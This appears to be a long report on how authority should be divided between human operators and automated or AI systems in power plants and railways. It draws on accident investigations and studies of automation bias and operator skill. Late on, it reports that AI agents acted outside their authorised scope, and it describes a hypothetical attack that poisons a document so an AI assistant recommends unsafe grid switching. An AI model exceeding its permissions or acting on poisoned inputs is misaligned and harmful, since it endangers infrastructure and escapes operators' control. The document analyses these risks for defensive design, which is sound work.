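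Much of a formula's advantage over human judgement comes from consistency. Kahneman and Klein describe an experiment in which 29 clinicians used personality test scores to decide whether patients were psychotic or neurotic. Lewis Goldberg fitted a formula to each clinician's decisions, then tested both the clinician and the formula on new cases. The formula was nearly always more accurate than the clinician it was based on. It contained nothing the clinician didn't know, but it weighed the scores the same way every time, whereas the clinician might judge the same case differently on another day.

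Kahneman and Klein point out that most of the tasks behind these results were noisy or very complex, with weak cues, and that people usually find strong cues by themselves if they get enough practice and quick feedback. The results therefore don't show that experts lack skill. Kahneman and Klein expect formulas to do clearly better than people where cues are weak, and also where the outcome is so predictable that the main danger is a lapse of attention, as with the automatic trains that carry passengers around airports. Routine route setting on a quiet afternoon is probably similar to the airport trains. A signaller's judgement there is excellent, but a machine may still do the job better because its attention doesn't lapse.

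A turbine also behaves more predictably than a psychiatric patient, so its operators have better cues to learn from. They can often gather more information too, for example by sending someone to check a valve. For these reasons, the results from medicine and psychology probably overstate how badly an experienced operator would do at diagnosing a familiar fault.

Estimating how long a repair will take is much more like the tasks Grove and colleagues reviewed. The cues are weak, repair times vary widely, and the person who makes the estimate may have gone home before the repair is finished. A railway with ten years of records could start from the typical time for that type of fault and let the dispatcher change it only for a specific reason, such as a technician's report that a part has to come from another depot.

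A decision rule based on past data needs enough similar cases, a measurable outcome, and conditions that won't soon change. An unusual crack in a turbine blade has too few similar cases, so the engineers' judgement may be the best guide available, even if it is poor.

### When operators get advice from AI

An owner might hope to combine the strengths of both by showing the operator the software's recommendation and letting him make the final decision. Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone (2024) tested this idea in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, a meta-analysis of 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023, which yielded 370 comparisons between people working with AI, people alone and AI alone.

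On average, people working with AI did 0.64 standard deviations better than people working alone, but 0.23 standard deviations worse than either the person or the AI alone, whichever was better. If simulator scores had a standard deviation of 10 points, the operator would gain about 6 points from the AI's advice, but the pair would score about 2 points below the better of the two working alone.

The average hides an important exception. When people were better than the AI to begin with, the combination tended to beat both, and when the AI was better, adding a person tended to make the result worse. Two of the experiments illustrate this:

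| Task | People alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Telling bird species apart | 81% | 73% | 90% |
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |

A likely reason is that people who are good at a task can also tell when the AI is wrong. Someone who is little better than chance at spotting fake reviews has no good basis for rejecting the AI's answer, and loses accuracy by doing so. The type of task also mattered. The losses were in making decisions, while creating something, such as a text, showed more promise, though far fewer experiments tested that.

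Most of this research was done in conditions unlike those of a control room. Participants typically judged separate cases on a screen, with little at stake and little time to get to know the AI. An operator may have years of practice with the software and information that it lacks. The AI in these experiments is also several generations old. The British trial of Automatic Route Setting is consistent with the finding that a machine's help improves people's results, but it can't show whether the signallers improved on the machine's results.

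For the hot-exhaust alarm, the owner should therefore test three arrangements on the simulator: the operator alone, the software alone, and the operator with the software's advice. If the third does worse than the software alone, giving the operator the final decision reduces accuracy. The owner might still keep this arrangement, but would need another reason, such as faults that the test left out.

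### The Cambrian line, October 2017

An incident on the Welsh coast shows how little a person's check may be worth when the machine supplies all the information for it. The Cambrian line has used ETCS since 2011, so drivers read their permitted speed from a screen in the cab, and there are no signals beside the track. In October 2017 the line had seven temporary speed restrictions, all near level crossings, to give people on the crossings enough time to see a train and get clear. Someone who can see a train from 100 metres away has 12 seconds if it is travelling at 30 kilometres an hour and 4.5 seconds at 80.

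According to the Rail Accident Investigation Branch's *Loss of safety critical signalling data on the Cambrian Coast line* (2019), the computer that gives trains permission to move restarted itself shortly after 11 pm on 19 October. It did this 10 to 12 times a year, whenever it met a conflict it could not resolve. The restart erased the speed restrictions from its memory. A second computer should have sent them again, but part of its program had stopped, probably because of a corrupted database. Investigators could not be certain because staff had deleted the evidence while trying to get the trains running again.

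The part that had stopped sent the restrictions to the first computer and updated the signallers' screen with what that computer was holding. The screen therefore went on showing the restrictions as they had been before the restart, each marked with a green flag. The signallers compared the screen with a printed list, as their instructions required, and everything matched, so they let the trains go.

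The next morning three trains ran over the line and their drivers reported nothing. At about 10:02 a fourth train passed through a 30 km/h restriction near Barmouth at about 80 km/h. Nobody was hurt. Its driver then told the signaller that his cab display was not showing the temporary speed restrictions, and a technician found that no train was receiving them. Several staff looked at the signallers' screen again that day and the flags were still green, according to the Rail Accident Investigation Branch's *Loss of speed restrictions on the Cambrian line* (2018).

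A driver caught the computer's mistake, and without him the fault might have lasted until a signaller next tried to enter a restriction. His experience may not be the reason he caught it, because the investigators don't say how he noticed. The restriction near Barmouth had been there since 2014, so he may have remembered it, or he may have read about it in the weekly notice that all drivers have to study. The other three drivers received the same notices and did not report the fault. The drivers' knowledge was valuable for finding a hidden fault but gave poor protection to people on the crossing, because the one driver who reported it did so after his train had gone through. The investigators add that staff rely heavily on the speed shown in the cab, which may override what they remember.

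The signallers also had a cue. After a normal restart the flags turned red, disappeared, and came back in green one at a time. That night they all came back at once. A signaller who understood the difference could have stopped the trains, but nobody had asked the signallers to watch the flags return. The cue was reliable, but they had almost no chance of learning what it meant, because they got little practice from about one restart a month, spread over all the shifts, and perhaps no feedback from an earlier failure.

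The designers knew the second computer did not meet the required safety level by itself, and counted on the signallers' check to make up the difference. That could work only if the screen got its information by a separate route. Suppose, for illustration, that the restrictions fail to load after one restart in 1,000, and that a signaller misses one mismatch in 100. If the check is independent, trains run without restrictions after one restart in 100,000, or about once in 8,300 years at 12 restarts a year. If the fault that stops the loading also freezes the screen, the check catches nothing and the interval falls to about 83 years. A more experienced signaller would make no difference, because the screen would not show the mismatch.

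An independent automatic check would have caught the fault before the first train left. The investigators say the screen could have received the restrictions by a path that did not depend on the failed part of the program, so that the flags would not have matched the list, or another program could have monitored whether that part was still running. The system already tested its data links every half second, but nothing tested whether the failed part was running.

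An even simpler remedy was to store the restrictions in memory that survives a restart. The supplier made this change to related equipment on a French high-speed line before ETCS came into use there. The Cambrian line has had such memory since May 2022. Stewart (2024) writes in *RAIB Report*, a letter from the British rail regulator, that tests showed the fault had been eliminated, but adds that testing can't fully guarantee software.

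### Whether machines can cope with something new

The drivers and signallers on the Cambrian line were dealing with a fault the designers had not foreseen. Many people think such surprises mean operators will always be needed. In Sharma and Pursiainen's careful version of this argument, some dangers are in no training data because nobody has imagined them. Some crises make sense only afterwards, and a few never do. In really new conditions, software may do nothing, repeat an earlier response or behave erratically. They think connected infrastructure will always produce surprises, even as technology improves.

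But much of this applies to experienced people too. If intuition is recognition, an expert has nothing to recognise in a situation unlike any he has seen. Kahneman and Klein give the example of firefighters in a skyscraper whose structural supports had unexpectedly lost their heat shielding. Klein's work is therefore a strong argument for trusting operators in familiar trouble but a weak one for trusting them in a new kind of crisis.

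Good experts in such a crisis may still be able to notice that it is new. Kahneman and Klein count this as a mark of real expertise. Some doctors, for example, sense that a case fits no familiar illness and start a deliberate search for the cause. An operator who does the same can slow the plant down, call a colleague and reason from physics, though he may not have time. Software can also detect new conditions in a crude way, as when a turbine's learned controller returns to the standard schedule in conditions that its training data did not cover.

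The evidence on whether software can also do the reasoning changed quickly in 2026. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of small computer games without instructions, so players have to work out the controls and the aim by trial and error. People can solve all of the games. When the ARC Prize Foundation released the benchmark in March, the best of the leading AI models scored 0.5 percent (*ARC-AGI-3*, 2026). In July, the foundation's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) reported a score of 30 percent for Anthropic's model of that name.

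*OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reports that in September the model scored 62.7 percent on the foundation's standard set-up and 99.9 percent on another that used OpenAI's own features for managing what the model keeps in view. These results make it hard to maintain that machines can handle only what they have seen before, and anyone who had based a staffing plan on that belief in March would have had to rethink it by September.

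But a games benchmark doesn't show how such a model would perform in a plant. A player can learn by trying things because a bad move does little harm, but an operator can't open a valve just to see what happens. The game also displays its true state, whereas the Cambrian signallers' screen was wrong. And a game has a definite aim, while in a blackout somebody has to decide whether to restore a hospital's supply first or protect the equipment that will restore everyone else's. The gap between 62.7 and 99.9 percent on the same day also shows how much the result depends on the software around the model, and a plant would need its own software.

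The models that did well at these games are also different from the software now running turbines and chemical plants. A general model's success at games does not make a controller that learned to adjust two valves any better at handling surprises. Anyone who wants to use the general model in a control room would have to test it there.

A fair test of operators against software could use a full plant simulator in which a team of engineers invents faults that neither side has met. Both sides would get the same displays, some of them wrong, and the same chance to ask staff on site for information. The engineers would score how often each side kept the plant safe and how long it took to realise that the fault was unfamiliar. Operators might do worse than their defenders expect, since stress and too much information would affect them too. The test would still cover only faults that the engineers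 could imagine and the simulator could reproduce.

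## Deciding who may overrule whom

Simulator tests can show whether the operator or the software is right more often. The two will still sometimes disagree in operation, so someone has to decide beforehand which prevails. An owner can give either one a limited right to overrule the other, rather than complete authority, and can choose differently for each decision.

### Four ways to divide the authority

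An owner can set up a machine so that nobody on shift can override it. The overspeed trip works this way while it is closing the fuel valves, and so does a railway interlocking in normal running. This suits dangers that an engineer can describe in a short rule, such as two trains on conflicting routes, where a wrong override could kill people and a needless stop only causes delay. But a failed track sensor can hold up every train until someone repairs it, so in practice railways provide some way to bypass the interlocking.

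A milder rule lets the operator overrule the machine after a delay, or once a second person has agreed. Even a minute's delay gives him time to look at another instrument, and a colleague new to the problem may think of a different explanation. But the rule is useless when the operator has only a few seconds to act, and the colleague adds little if he relies on the same information. On the Cambrian line, a second signaller could have checked the same frozen screen and agreed that all was well.

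Emergency stop buttons follow another principle, under which a person may stop the machine but may not force it to act. Either the operator or the protection system can stop a gas turbine, for instance, and neither can overrule the other's stop. A mistaken stop then costs money but doesn't kill anyone, provided that the stopped state is safe.

The remaining choice is to give people the final say. Jalaeian, Morey and Rayo (2025) argue for this in general in *Joint Activity Design Heuristics for Enhancing Human-Machine Collaboration*, where one of their 14 rules for designers is to defer to people. They reason that users are responsible for what a system does, so users must be able to take full control of it. Their example is the Boeing 737 Max, whose software kept pushing the nose down while the pilots fought to bring it up. Two aircraft crashed, killing 346 people.

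That software was acting on a false sensor reading, and an aircraft in flight has no safe stop, so the pilots needed a quick and obvious way to override it. Jalaeian and colleagues also distinguish a hard stop, in which a machine blocks the user's work, from a takeover, in which it acts in the user's place. A mistaken interlocking leaves trains standing, but a mistaken takeover can make matters worse every second, so the case for a human override is much stronger for takeovers. Letting people overrule every system is harder to defend, because people have also overridden equipment that was right. Jalaeian and colleagues based their rules on a review of 120 articles and two rounds of comments from practitioners, and they say the rules still need testing in practice.

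### What a right to overrule costs

A human override is worth having only if the operator uses it well. In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) measure oversight by whether it makes harm less likely and less severe. They warn that people who intervene can add errors of their own.

Suppose a machine makes 100,000 decisions and gets 100 of them wrong. The operator catches 80 of the errors but also overrules 1 percent of the 99,900 correct decisions, which makes 999 needless interventions. Letting him overrule the machine therefore reduces total harm only if an uncorrected error does more than about 12.5 times as much harm as a needless intervention.

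In general, if the machine is wrong in a share p of its decisions, and the operator catches a share h of the errors and overrules a share f of the correct decisions, the right pays when

L/K > f(1 − p)/(p·h).

Only 80 of his 1,079 interventions, or 7 percent, are justified. The justified ones usually cost something too, and including those costs raises the threshold to about 13.5. The table omits them and shows how the threshold moves when one assumption changes.

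| Assumption | Errors caught | Needless interventions | L must exceed K by a factor of |
|---|---|---|---|
| As above | 80 | 999 | 12.5 |
| Operator overrules only 0.1% of correct decisions | 80 | 100 | 1.25 |
| A second person must agree, and does so for 90% of justified and 20% of needless interventions | 72 | 200 | 2.8 |
| Machine errs 10 times instead of 100 | 8 | 1,000 | 125 |

The last row supports those who expect machines to displace operators. If the machine becomes ten times as reliable and the operator stays the same, the operator's right to overrule it becomes ten times harder to justify. The operator could offset this by intervening less often, but with only ten errors in 100,000 decisions, he gets very little practice at recognising one. But the few errors that remain may be unusually damaging, which would also raise L.

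The form of the intervention matters just as much. Suppose an uncorrected error by an automatic metro train costs €100,000 on average. The operator can intervene by holding the train at a platform for a few minutes, and a needless hold might cost €500. If the errors he catches save €8 million and the needless holds cost €0.5 million, he should have the right to stop the train.

If he can stop the train only in a long tunnel, a needless stop blocks the trains behind, may take hours to clear, and sometimes leads passengers to climb down onto the track. At an average of €20,000 each, the needless stops cost €20 million, and the right to overrule makes a net loss of €12 million. The railway could then take the right away or give him a better way to use it, such as an order to stop at the next station. The operator of a turbine run by a learned controller can already put it back on its standard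 schedule without shutting it down.

The costs are reversed when the signaller wants to force a movement that the machine is blocking. If the machine is wrong, it holds a train for no reason, which might cost €10,000 in delay, whereas a mistaken signaller sends a train into danger. If one such mistake in ten ends in a collision costing €20 million, each costs €2 million on average, so the signaller would have to be right 200 times to make up for being wrong once. It therefore makes sense to let the same signaller stop trains freely but give them almost no authority to force trains past a signal.

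These percentages are invented. An owner could estimate real ones only by recording every override and finding out afterwards who was right. The calculations also assume that the operator's mistakes are spread evenly over the year, but in an emergency he may make several for the same reason, when they do the most harm.

### Three Mile Island: the operators switched off the cooling

At about four in the morning on 28 March 1979, a fault in the water supply to the steam generators shut down the turbine and then the reactor at Unit 2 of the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. Pressure rose in the reactor's cooling circuit, and a relief valve opened as designed. It then stuck open instead of closing, and the reactor began to lose cooling water. About two minutes into the accident, emergency pumps started automatically and forced more water in.

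The operators had no instrument that showed directly how much water covered the reactor core. They judged it from the level in the pressuriser, a tank connected to the circuit. That level was rising even though the circuit was losing water, because steam was forming elsewhere and pushing water into the tank. They had been trained not to let the tank fill completely, so within a few minutes they stopped one emergency pump and cut the flow from the rest to a trickle.

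At Three Mile Island in 1979, a lamp on the control panel seemed to show that a relief valve had closed, but it showed only that the control system had sent the signal to close it. Water kept escaping for more than two hours, until staff shut a second valve in the same pipe. About half of the core melted. The presidential commission that investigated concluded that the accident would have been a fairly minor incident if the staff had left the emergency cooling on in the early stages. It also criticised their training, their procedures and the design of the control room.

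If the machine's decision had been final, the core would probably have survived. But operators sometimes need to cut these pumps back, because pumping more water into a full circuit can force water out through the safety valves. A permanent ban on interfering would have replaced the danger to the core with this lesser one.

Letting operators stop the automatic system but not force it to act would have given no protection, because the operators did stop it. Switching off equipment is safe only if the plant is safer without it, and this plant needed its emergency pumps. An owner who writes that the operator may always stop the automatic system should therefore list the systems this covers.

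Requiring a second person's consent would probably not have helped either. In 1977, operators at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio also cut back the emergency pumps after a relief valve stuck open. Their reactor was running at low power, so they avoided serious damage. At Three Mile Island, a colleague with the same training and the same view of the pressuriser might well have agreed to cut back the pumps.

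In April 1979 the American nuclear regulator told owners of similar reactors that, once the emergency pumps had started, operators should normally leave them on for at least 20 minutes and until the cooling water was at least 50°F (28°C) below its boiling point. Operators could still overrule the automatic system, but they first had to check how close the water was to boiling, which bore directly on the danger. The temperature requirement was probably more useful than the delay, because looking at the same misleading level for another 20 minutes might have changed nothing.

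### Bad Aibling: the dispatcher let a train past the signal

On 9 February 2016, two passenger trains collided head-on on the single-track line between Bad Aibling and Kolbermoor in Bavaria, killing twelve people. The trains should have passed each other at Kolbermoor station. The Bundesstelle für Eisenbahnunfalluntersuchung, Germany's federal rail accident investigation agency, set out what happened in *Untersuchungsbericht Zugkollision, 09.02.2016, Bad Aibling* (2018).

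The dispatcher's first mistake was to clear the westbound train too early for departure from Kolbermoor. He probably did so at about 6:29, as soon as his colleague at Rosenheim had offered him the train, and then forgot about it. Later he tried to clear the signal at Bad Aibling for the eastbound train. The interlocking correctly kept that signal at danger because the line was already reserved for the westbound train. His control desk did not show the reason, and he assumed that the equipment had failed.

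He then used the substitute signal, a set of white lights used to direct a driver past a main signal at danger, both at the station exit and at the next signal along the line. When he realised his mistake, he made an emergency radio call, but he chose the wrong one of the two kinds on his menu, and it did not reach the drivers. The investigators concluded that the other call could have prevented the collision, which happened at 6:47.

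Most override devices of this kind come with a safeguard, but the German one had almost none. According to Pachl (2018), in *Das Ersatzsignal*, the substitute signal bypasses every technical protection function. The dispatcher alone has to establish that the line is clear, and the train may then continue without running on sight. Running on sight means going slowly enough for the driver to stop short of anything he sees. A counter records each use of the signal, but the dispatcher doesn't need anyone else's agreement to use it.

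This freedom grew in stages. Berlin's suburban railway first tried such a signal in the 1920s, to save the time spent carrying written orders to drivers. At first railways used it mainly at station entrances, and its circuit could still include a contact that let it work only when the interlocking had secured the route. In 1943 the transport ministry told railways to leave that contact out. In 1948 the railway administration in the British and American occupation zones allowed the signal at almost every main signal, to speed up traffic. The extra authority here went to a human, the dispatcher, but some people expect the limits on AI to loosen in the same way, one reasonable step at a time.

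The equipment also gave him poor information. On the stretch west of Bad Aibling, his desk showed a yellow strip along the track whenever a train had permission to enter it. On the stretch to Kolbermoor, the strip stayed dark. Arrows showing the permitted direction would have helped, and the railway's rules had called for them since 1984. The rulebook described in great detail how dispatchers should deal with a fault, but it left out the step of checking whether there was one.

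Prosecutors saw the case differently at first, and soon after the crash one of them called it "a terrible individual failure" (in translation), according to stol.it, a South Tyrolean news site. The dispatcher had been playing a game on his phone while on duty. In December 2016 a court in Traunstein convicted him of negligent homicide and negligent bodily harm and sentenced him to three and a half years in prison. The accident investigators, who do not assign guilt, could not tell whether he would have forgotten the westbound train without the game. They attributed the collision to his errors, but also to incomplete feedback from the equipment, rules that were hard to apply and inadequate local instructions.

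Making the interlocking's refusal final would have prevented the accident, but a failed sensor could then close a line for hours. Other railways use less drastic limits. Pachl reports that Dutch and North American dispatchers can use their equivalent signal only once the route is locked, and that the train must then run on sight. In Switzerland, the first train over a faulty section always runs on sight, even if the dispatcher has good evidence that the track is clear. Pachl thinks this rule is extremely effective because dispatchers nearly always make the decisive mistakes when switching from normal running to the fallback, when they are surprised and short of time. Swiss trains are also among Europe's most punctual, so the rule can't be causing much delay.

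Running on sight makes a wrong override far less dangerous when the obstacle is standing still. At a braking rate of 0.8 metres per second squared, a train needs about 480 metres to stop from 100 kilometres an hour, but only 77 metres from 40. Running on sight helps less against an oncoming train that has a green signal. Two trains three kilometres apart, both travelling at 90 kilometres an hour, meet after 60 seconds. If one is travelling at 40 instead, they meet after 83 seconds. The extra 23 seconds might be enough for an emergency call, provided the dispatcher makes the right one.

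On a single track it would be better to block the substitute signal whenever a train already has permission to come the other way, a possible remedy suggested by the Bundesstelle für Eisenbahnunfalluntersuchung. The dispatcher could still get trains past a failed sensor and would lose only the power to send one train towards another. The interlocking's record of the oncoming train might be wrong. For that rare case the railway could still require a written order and a call to the neighbouring station, which would take several minutes but would bring in someone with separate information.

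### August 2019: trains that their drivers could not restart

The British power cut of 9 August 2019 raised the opposite problem, because a machine stopped and the person present had no authority to restart it. Late that afternoon, after lightning struck a transmission line, an offshore wind farm and a gas-fired power station lost output almost at once. The grid's frequency fell from its normal 50 hertz to 48.8, and automatic load shedding disconnected about 1.1 million customers. The frequency returned to normal within about five minutes.

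The railway's overhead wires north of London kept their power, but about 60 commuter trains of two related Siemens types shut down automatically when the frequency dropped below 49 hertz. Their specification required them to keep running through a short dip to 48.5 hertz. Drivers restarted roughly half of the trains. The others had newer software that prevented a restart until a technician came aboard with a laptop. Passengers were stuck for hours, and staff had to lead some of them off along the track.

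An abnormal power supply can damage a train's electrical equipment, so a protective shutdown can be sensible even if it occurs a little too readily. But the danger passed within minutes, and the lockout remained. The designers had in effect prevented the driver from overriding it and left that right to people miles away. That might work for a single broken train, but if 30 trains need a technician, six technicians are on duty and each train takes an hour including travel, the last passengers wait five hours.

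A stationary train is safe for a short time. It is no longer safe after an hour or two on a summer evening, when there is no air conditioning and passengers are starting to force the doors. Every stranded train also traps the trains behind it. A better rule would have let the driver restart once the supply had been normal for a minute, perhaps at reduced power and for a limited number of attempts. The train's own sensors could have checked that condition, much as instruments in a nuclear plant check the margin to boiling for the pumps.

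Anyone who designs an automatic stop should decide who may end it, and check whether that person could do so for every machine at once. A disturbance on the grid reaches every train in the same second, whereas a fault in one train might affect nobody else.

### Putting conventional protection around AI

With AI, the owner must choose between these rules while knowing less about how the machine might fail. The international standards bodies ISO and IEC addressed this in a 2024 technical report, *Functional safety and AI systems* (ISO/IEC TR 5469). The report, which offers guidance rather than requirements, distinguishes between using AI inside a safety function and using safety functions without AI to protect equipment that an AI controls. The second arrangement is easier to justify because engineers can test a conventional trip by established methods and need not prove that the AI will always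 operate safely. An example is a learned turbine controller kept within limits, with an overspeed trip beyond them.

The same arrangement would suit the software that reduces a gas turbine's load when the exhaust-temperature alarm sounds. The operator could be allowed to cancel the reduction, but neither he nor the software could change the temperature at which the turbine trips. If the software reduces the load unnecessarily and he fails to notice, the plant loses some output. If he cancels a necessary reduction, the turbine trips, which is expensive but does not wreck it.

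Cyber-security agencies from seven countries, led by America's CISA and its Australian counterpart, give similar advice in *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025). Operational technology means the computers and devices that control physical equipment. The agencies write that large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in these systems, because they can invent plausible but false information. Such models have improved since December 2025, but a protection system must be shown to work nearly every time.

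For AI that controls equipment directly, the agencies want owners to limit what it may do without a person in the loop. They also acknowledge that trouble can escalate before an operator knows of it. They suggest requiring the AI to hand the decision to a person in certain cases, for example when a measurement crosses a safety threshold or a separate sensor gives a conflicting reading. If the AI's performance falls below a set level, the plant should return to conventional automation or manual control. Owners should ask suppliers to specify when operators can switch AI features off. They should also log the AI's decisions under its own identity, so that investigators can tell its actions from a person's.

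CISA and its partners also advise owners to compare an AI system's false alarms with how often real faults occur. The same calculation applies to the operator's needless interventions, and the AI can perform just as badly. An AI monitor that wrongly stops a plant in 1 percent of normal hours would cause about 88 needless stops in a year of continuous running. All this advice is voluntary, and the agencies note that most existing technical standards for AI are designed for office computing rather than industrial control.

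A person's approval is a weak safeguard if an attacker can influence what that person reads. *SoK* (Thapa, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on advanced AI in critical infrastructure, describes a hypothetical grid operator who uses an AI assistant to help diagnose faults. An attacker alters one of the documents the assistant draws on, and the assistant recommends a switching action that is plausible but unsafe. The operator is tired and short of time, and the recommendation appears to follow procedure, so he approves it. He could have rejected the advice, but he had no separate source of information to check it against.

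Thapa and colleagues propose bounded deployment, which restricts an AI system's permissions, its connections and the damage it could do, provides a way to undo its actions, and requires human approval for some of them. In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that some of their AI agents, programs that carry out tasks by themselves, had acted outside their authorised scope, so such limits should be built into equipment that the AI cannot alter. Thapa and colleagues don't test how well bounded deployment works, and it protects only against actions that somebody thought to exclude. A railway interlocking would stop an AI dispatcher from sending two trains on to the same track, but not from holding every express behind a freight train.

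Conventional protection may do just as little to prevent the accident that Gartner (2026) predicts. In February the research and advisory company forecast that misconfigured AI would shut down national critical infrastructure in a G20 country by 2028. It gives the example of a model that misclassifies ordinary demand as instability and disconnects whole regions from the grid. Disconnecting customers is a normal command, so protection systems might not block it. Gartner sells advice on such risks, and its announcement contains no data or probability.

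Gartner recommends a "kill-switch" or other override that only authorised operators can use, realistic tests of every change to the AI's settings, and a way to reverse those changes. A kill switch would stop the model from disconnecting more regions, but it would not reconnect those already without power, and someone would then have to balance the grid. Restricting the switch to authorised operators keeps out intruders, but it also requires one of them to be in the control room at all hours, with the right password and permission to use the switch without first phoning a manager.

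## Keeping operators able to take over

The right to overrule an AI system is useless to operators who can no longer run their plant without it, because they would run the plant worse than the system they doubt.

### How automation removes the practice it relies on

In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge argued that the usual way of automating a plant makes operators less able to take over. Designers automate the tasks they know how to specify and leave the rest to operators. Operators must still handle faults and emergencies, which are rare and difficult, but they no longer do the easy daily work that taught them how the plant behaves.

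Experienced operators can move a process to a new level with a few well-timed actions. Once out of practice, they may overcorrect, making the process swing around its target, and then have trouble telling whether a fault or their own actions are causing the swings. They usually take over because something has gone wrong, which requires more skill than normal operation, but lack of practice has reduced the skill they have.

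The operator of an automated plant loses knowledge of it too, because people recall best what they use often. He also lacks an up-to-date picture of what the plant is doing. This is called the out-of-the-loop problem, and it can affect someone whose skills are still good. Bainbridge notes that operators of manually controlled plants might arrive a quarter to half an hour before taking over, to get a feel for the process. An operator who has to take over from a machine immediately doesn't have that time.

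Telling an operator to watch more carefully does not help much. Studies of vigilance found that even highly motivated people can't keep their visual attention on something for more than about half an hour when very little happens. Alarms can monitor the process instead, but then somebody has to notice when the alarms fail. Some plants require operators to write down readings at intervals, but Bainbridge points out that people can copy numbers without noticing what they are.

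Automatic control can also hide a developing fault by compensating for it. Suppose a gas turbine's learned controller is allowed to correct the fuel split by up to two percentage points. If a valve slowly wears, the correction might grow from half a point to two while every reading stays normal. The operator learns of the fault when the controller reaches its limit. A display showing how much of the allowed correction is in use would have warned the operator weeks earlier.

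### One takeover in ten years

Suppose operators have to take over from a control room's AI once every two years, and five crews share the work equally. Each crew then handles an average of one takeover every ten years. If takeovers happen at random, a given crew has a 37 percent chance (e⁻¹) of handling none in ten years, so about two of the five crews would go that long without one.

Operators also leave. If a tenth of the staff go each year, only 35 percent of those who ran the plant before the AI arrived will still be there after ten years. Bainbridge already worried in 1983 that automated plants were relying on the skills of former manual operators, which later generations could not be expected to have. If she is right, results from a test in the first year after installation will be too reassuring, because the operators will still have skills they acquired under the old system.

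A more reliable AI gives operators even less practice at taking over. If they have to step in only once every 20 years, each of five crews will wait a century on average for its turn. Bainbridge calls it perhaps the final irony that the most successful automation may need the greatest investment in training operators.

### Whether more automation makes failures worse

Bainbridge drew on earlier studies and examples from industry, and did not test her argument as a whole. In 2014 Linda Onnasch and three colleagues tested part of it by pooling 18 experiments that each compared at least two degrees of automation. The degree is low if software only points out a fault, and high if it also chooses and carries out the response. The researchers used a scale from −1 to +1 to measure how closely people's performance tracked the degree of automation.

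More automation was associated with better routine performance (+0.51, from 16 experiments), but with worse performance when the automation broke down and people had to do the task by hand (−0.34, from nine experiments). People also tended to be less aware of what was going on when more was automated. Onnasch and her colleagues call this the lumberjack effect, because the higher the tree, the harder it falls. The numbers measure how consistently the pattern appeared and are a poor guide to how large the harm was.

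The trade-off was steepest in six experiments where automation went from analysing information to choosing the action. The figures were +0.68 for routine work and −0.90 for breakdowns, though not all six experiments measured breakdowns. An owner who expects operators to take over might therefore let software diagnose a fault but leave operators to choose the response. *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload*, one of the 18 experiments, suggests that operators should also carry out the response. Its participants benefited most when software executed the task, but they recovered less well if it failed.

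The participants in 14 of the 18 experiments were students. Jamieson and Skraaning (2020), in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, looked for the same effect in licensed nuclear crews working through realistic procedures in a full-plant simulator. The crews used a manual version of the procedure software and versions with three degrees of automation. They were more aware of the situation with more automation, and the researchers found no effect on workload or on how the crews handled failures.

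Jamieson and Skraaning (2018), in *Apostasy in Level of Automation Modelling*, had already reported similar results from other nuclear simulators. In one study, automation took a plant from a cold start to half power, and operators who weren't used to such automation stepped in when systems failed. In 17 of the 144 cases the researchers sorted, the operators were probably out of the loop. Experts examined those 17, and the researchers concluded that the expected decline in performance had not occurred. In another study, automated procedures made routine work more efficient and had no effect on the response to failures.

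Supporters of the lumberjack effect did not accept this as a proper test. In *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues point out that a valve in the plant failed in the 2020 experiment, while the procedure software kept working. Working software might well help a crew deal with a stuck valve. They add that eight crews in each condition may have been too few to reveal a difference. Awareness was measured by asking crews which readings were important, but they also needed to know whether a particular valve was open. The crews did report more out-of-the-loop difficulty with more automation, which fits the lumberjack effect.

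The objection about the valve is the most serious, because an owner mainly wants to know what happens when the AI itself goes wrong. But the critics also have few results from real control rooms, and they accept that the question is still open there. Jamieson and Skraaning believe that complex plants are fundamentally different from simple laboratory tasks, so laboratory findings may not apply to them at all.

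The participants' training may also explain part of the difference. Licensed nuclear crews practise regularly on simulators and arrive with their skills intact, whereas a student has only just learned the task. Bainbridge would expect well-trained crews to cope. Experiments like these also last only hours or days, so they can measure a loss of awareness but hardly the loss of skill over ten years. The nuclear results are some comfort to an owner who trains operators as thoroughly as nuclear companies do, but they don't show that he could safely stop that training.

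### Following the machine when it is wrong

Automation bias can also cause an operator to fail while the AI is still running. He may act on wrong advice, or overlook a problem because the machine did not report it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) concludes that the bias persists with new AI tools and that its strength appears to depend on the task, the interface and who is accountable.

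*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to establish trust, but 12 of the other 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from 80 to 20 percent among the least experienced radiologists and from 82 to 46 percent among the most experienced.

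Falls like these would greatly reduce the value of a right to overrule the machine. In the earlier example, the operator caught 80 of the machine's 100 errors, and his right to overrule it did more good than harm if an uncorrected error was more than 12.5 times as harmful as a needless intervention. If he caught only 46 errors, an uncorrected error would have to be more than about 22 times as harmful, and if he caught only 20, more than 50 times.

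Most control-room staff are probably less prone to automation bias than the typical participant in such research. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found nine studies with evidence of the bias and four without. Five of the nine used online workers who had no stake in the task and earned more by finishing quickly. All four studies without the bias used experts on tasks from their own field. However, the radiologists were also experts, so expertise doesn't always prevent the bias.

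Recent simulator studies of control rooms show why owners want AI advice. *Managing the unexpected* (2025) compared a group that had AI advice with a group that had only prioritised alarms and digital procedures. The group with AI was significantly more accurate and faced fewer alarms in one scenario, and reacted faster in two. But this kind of comparison can't show how an operator who has relied on AI advice for five years would manage if they lost it.

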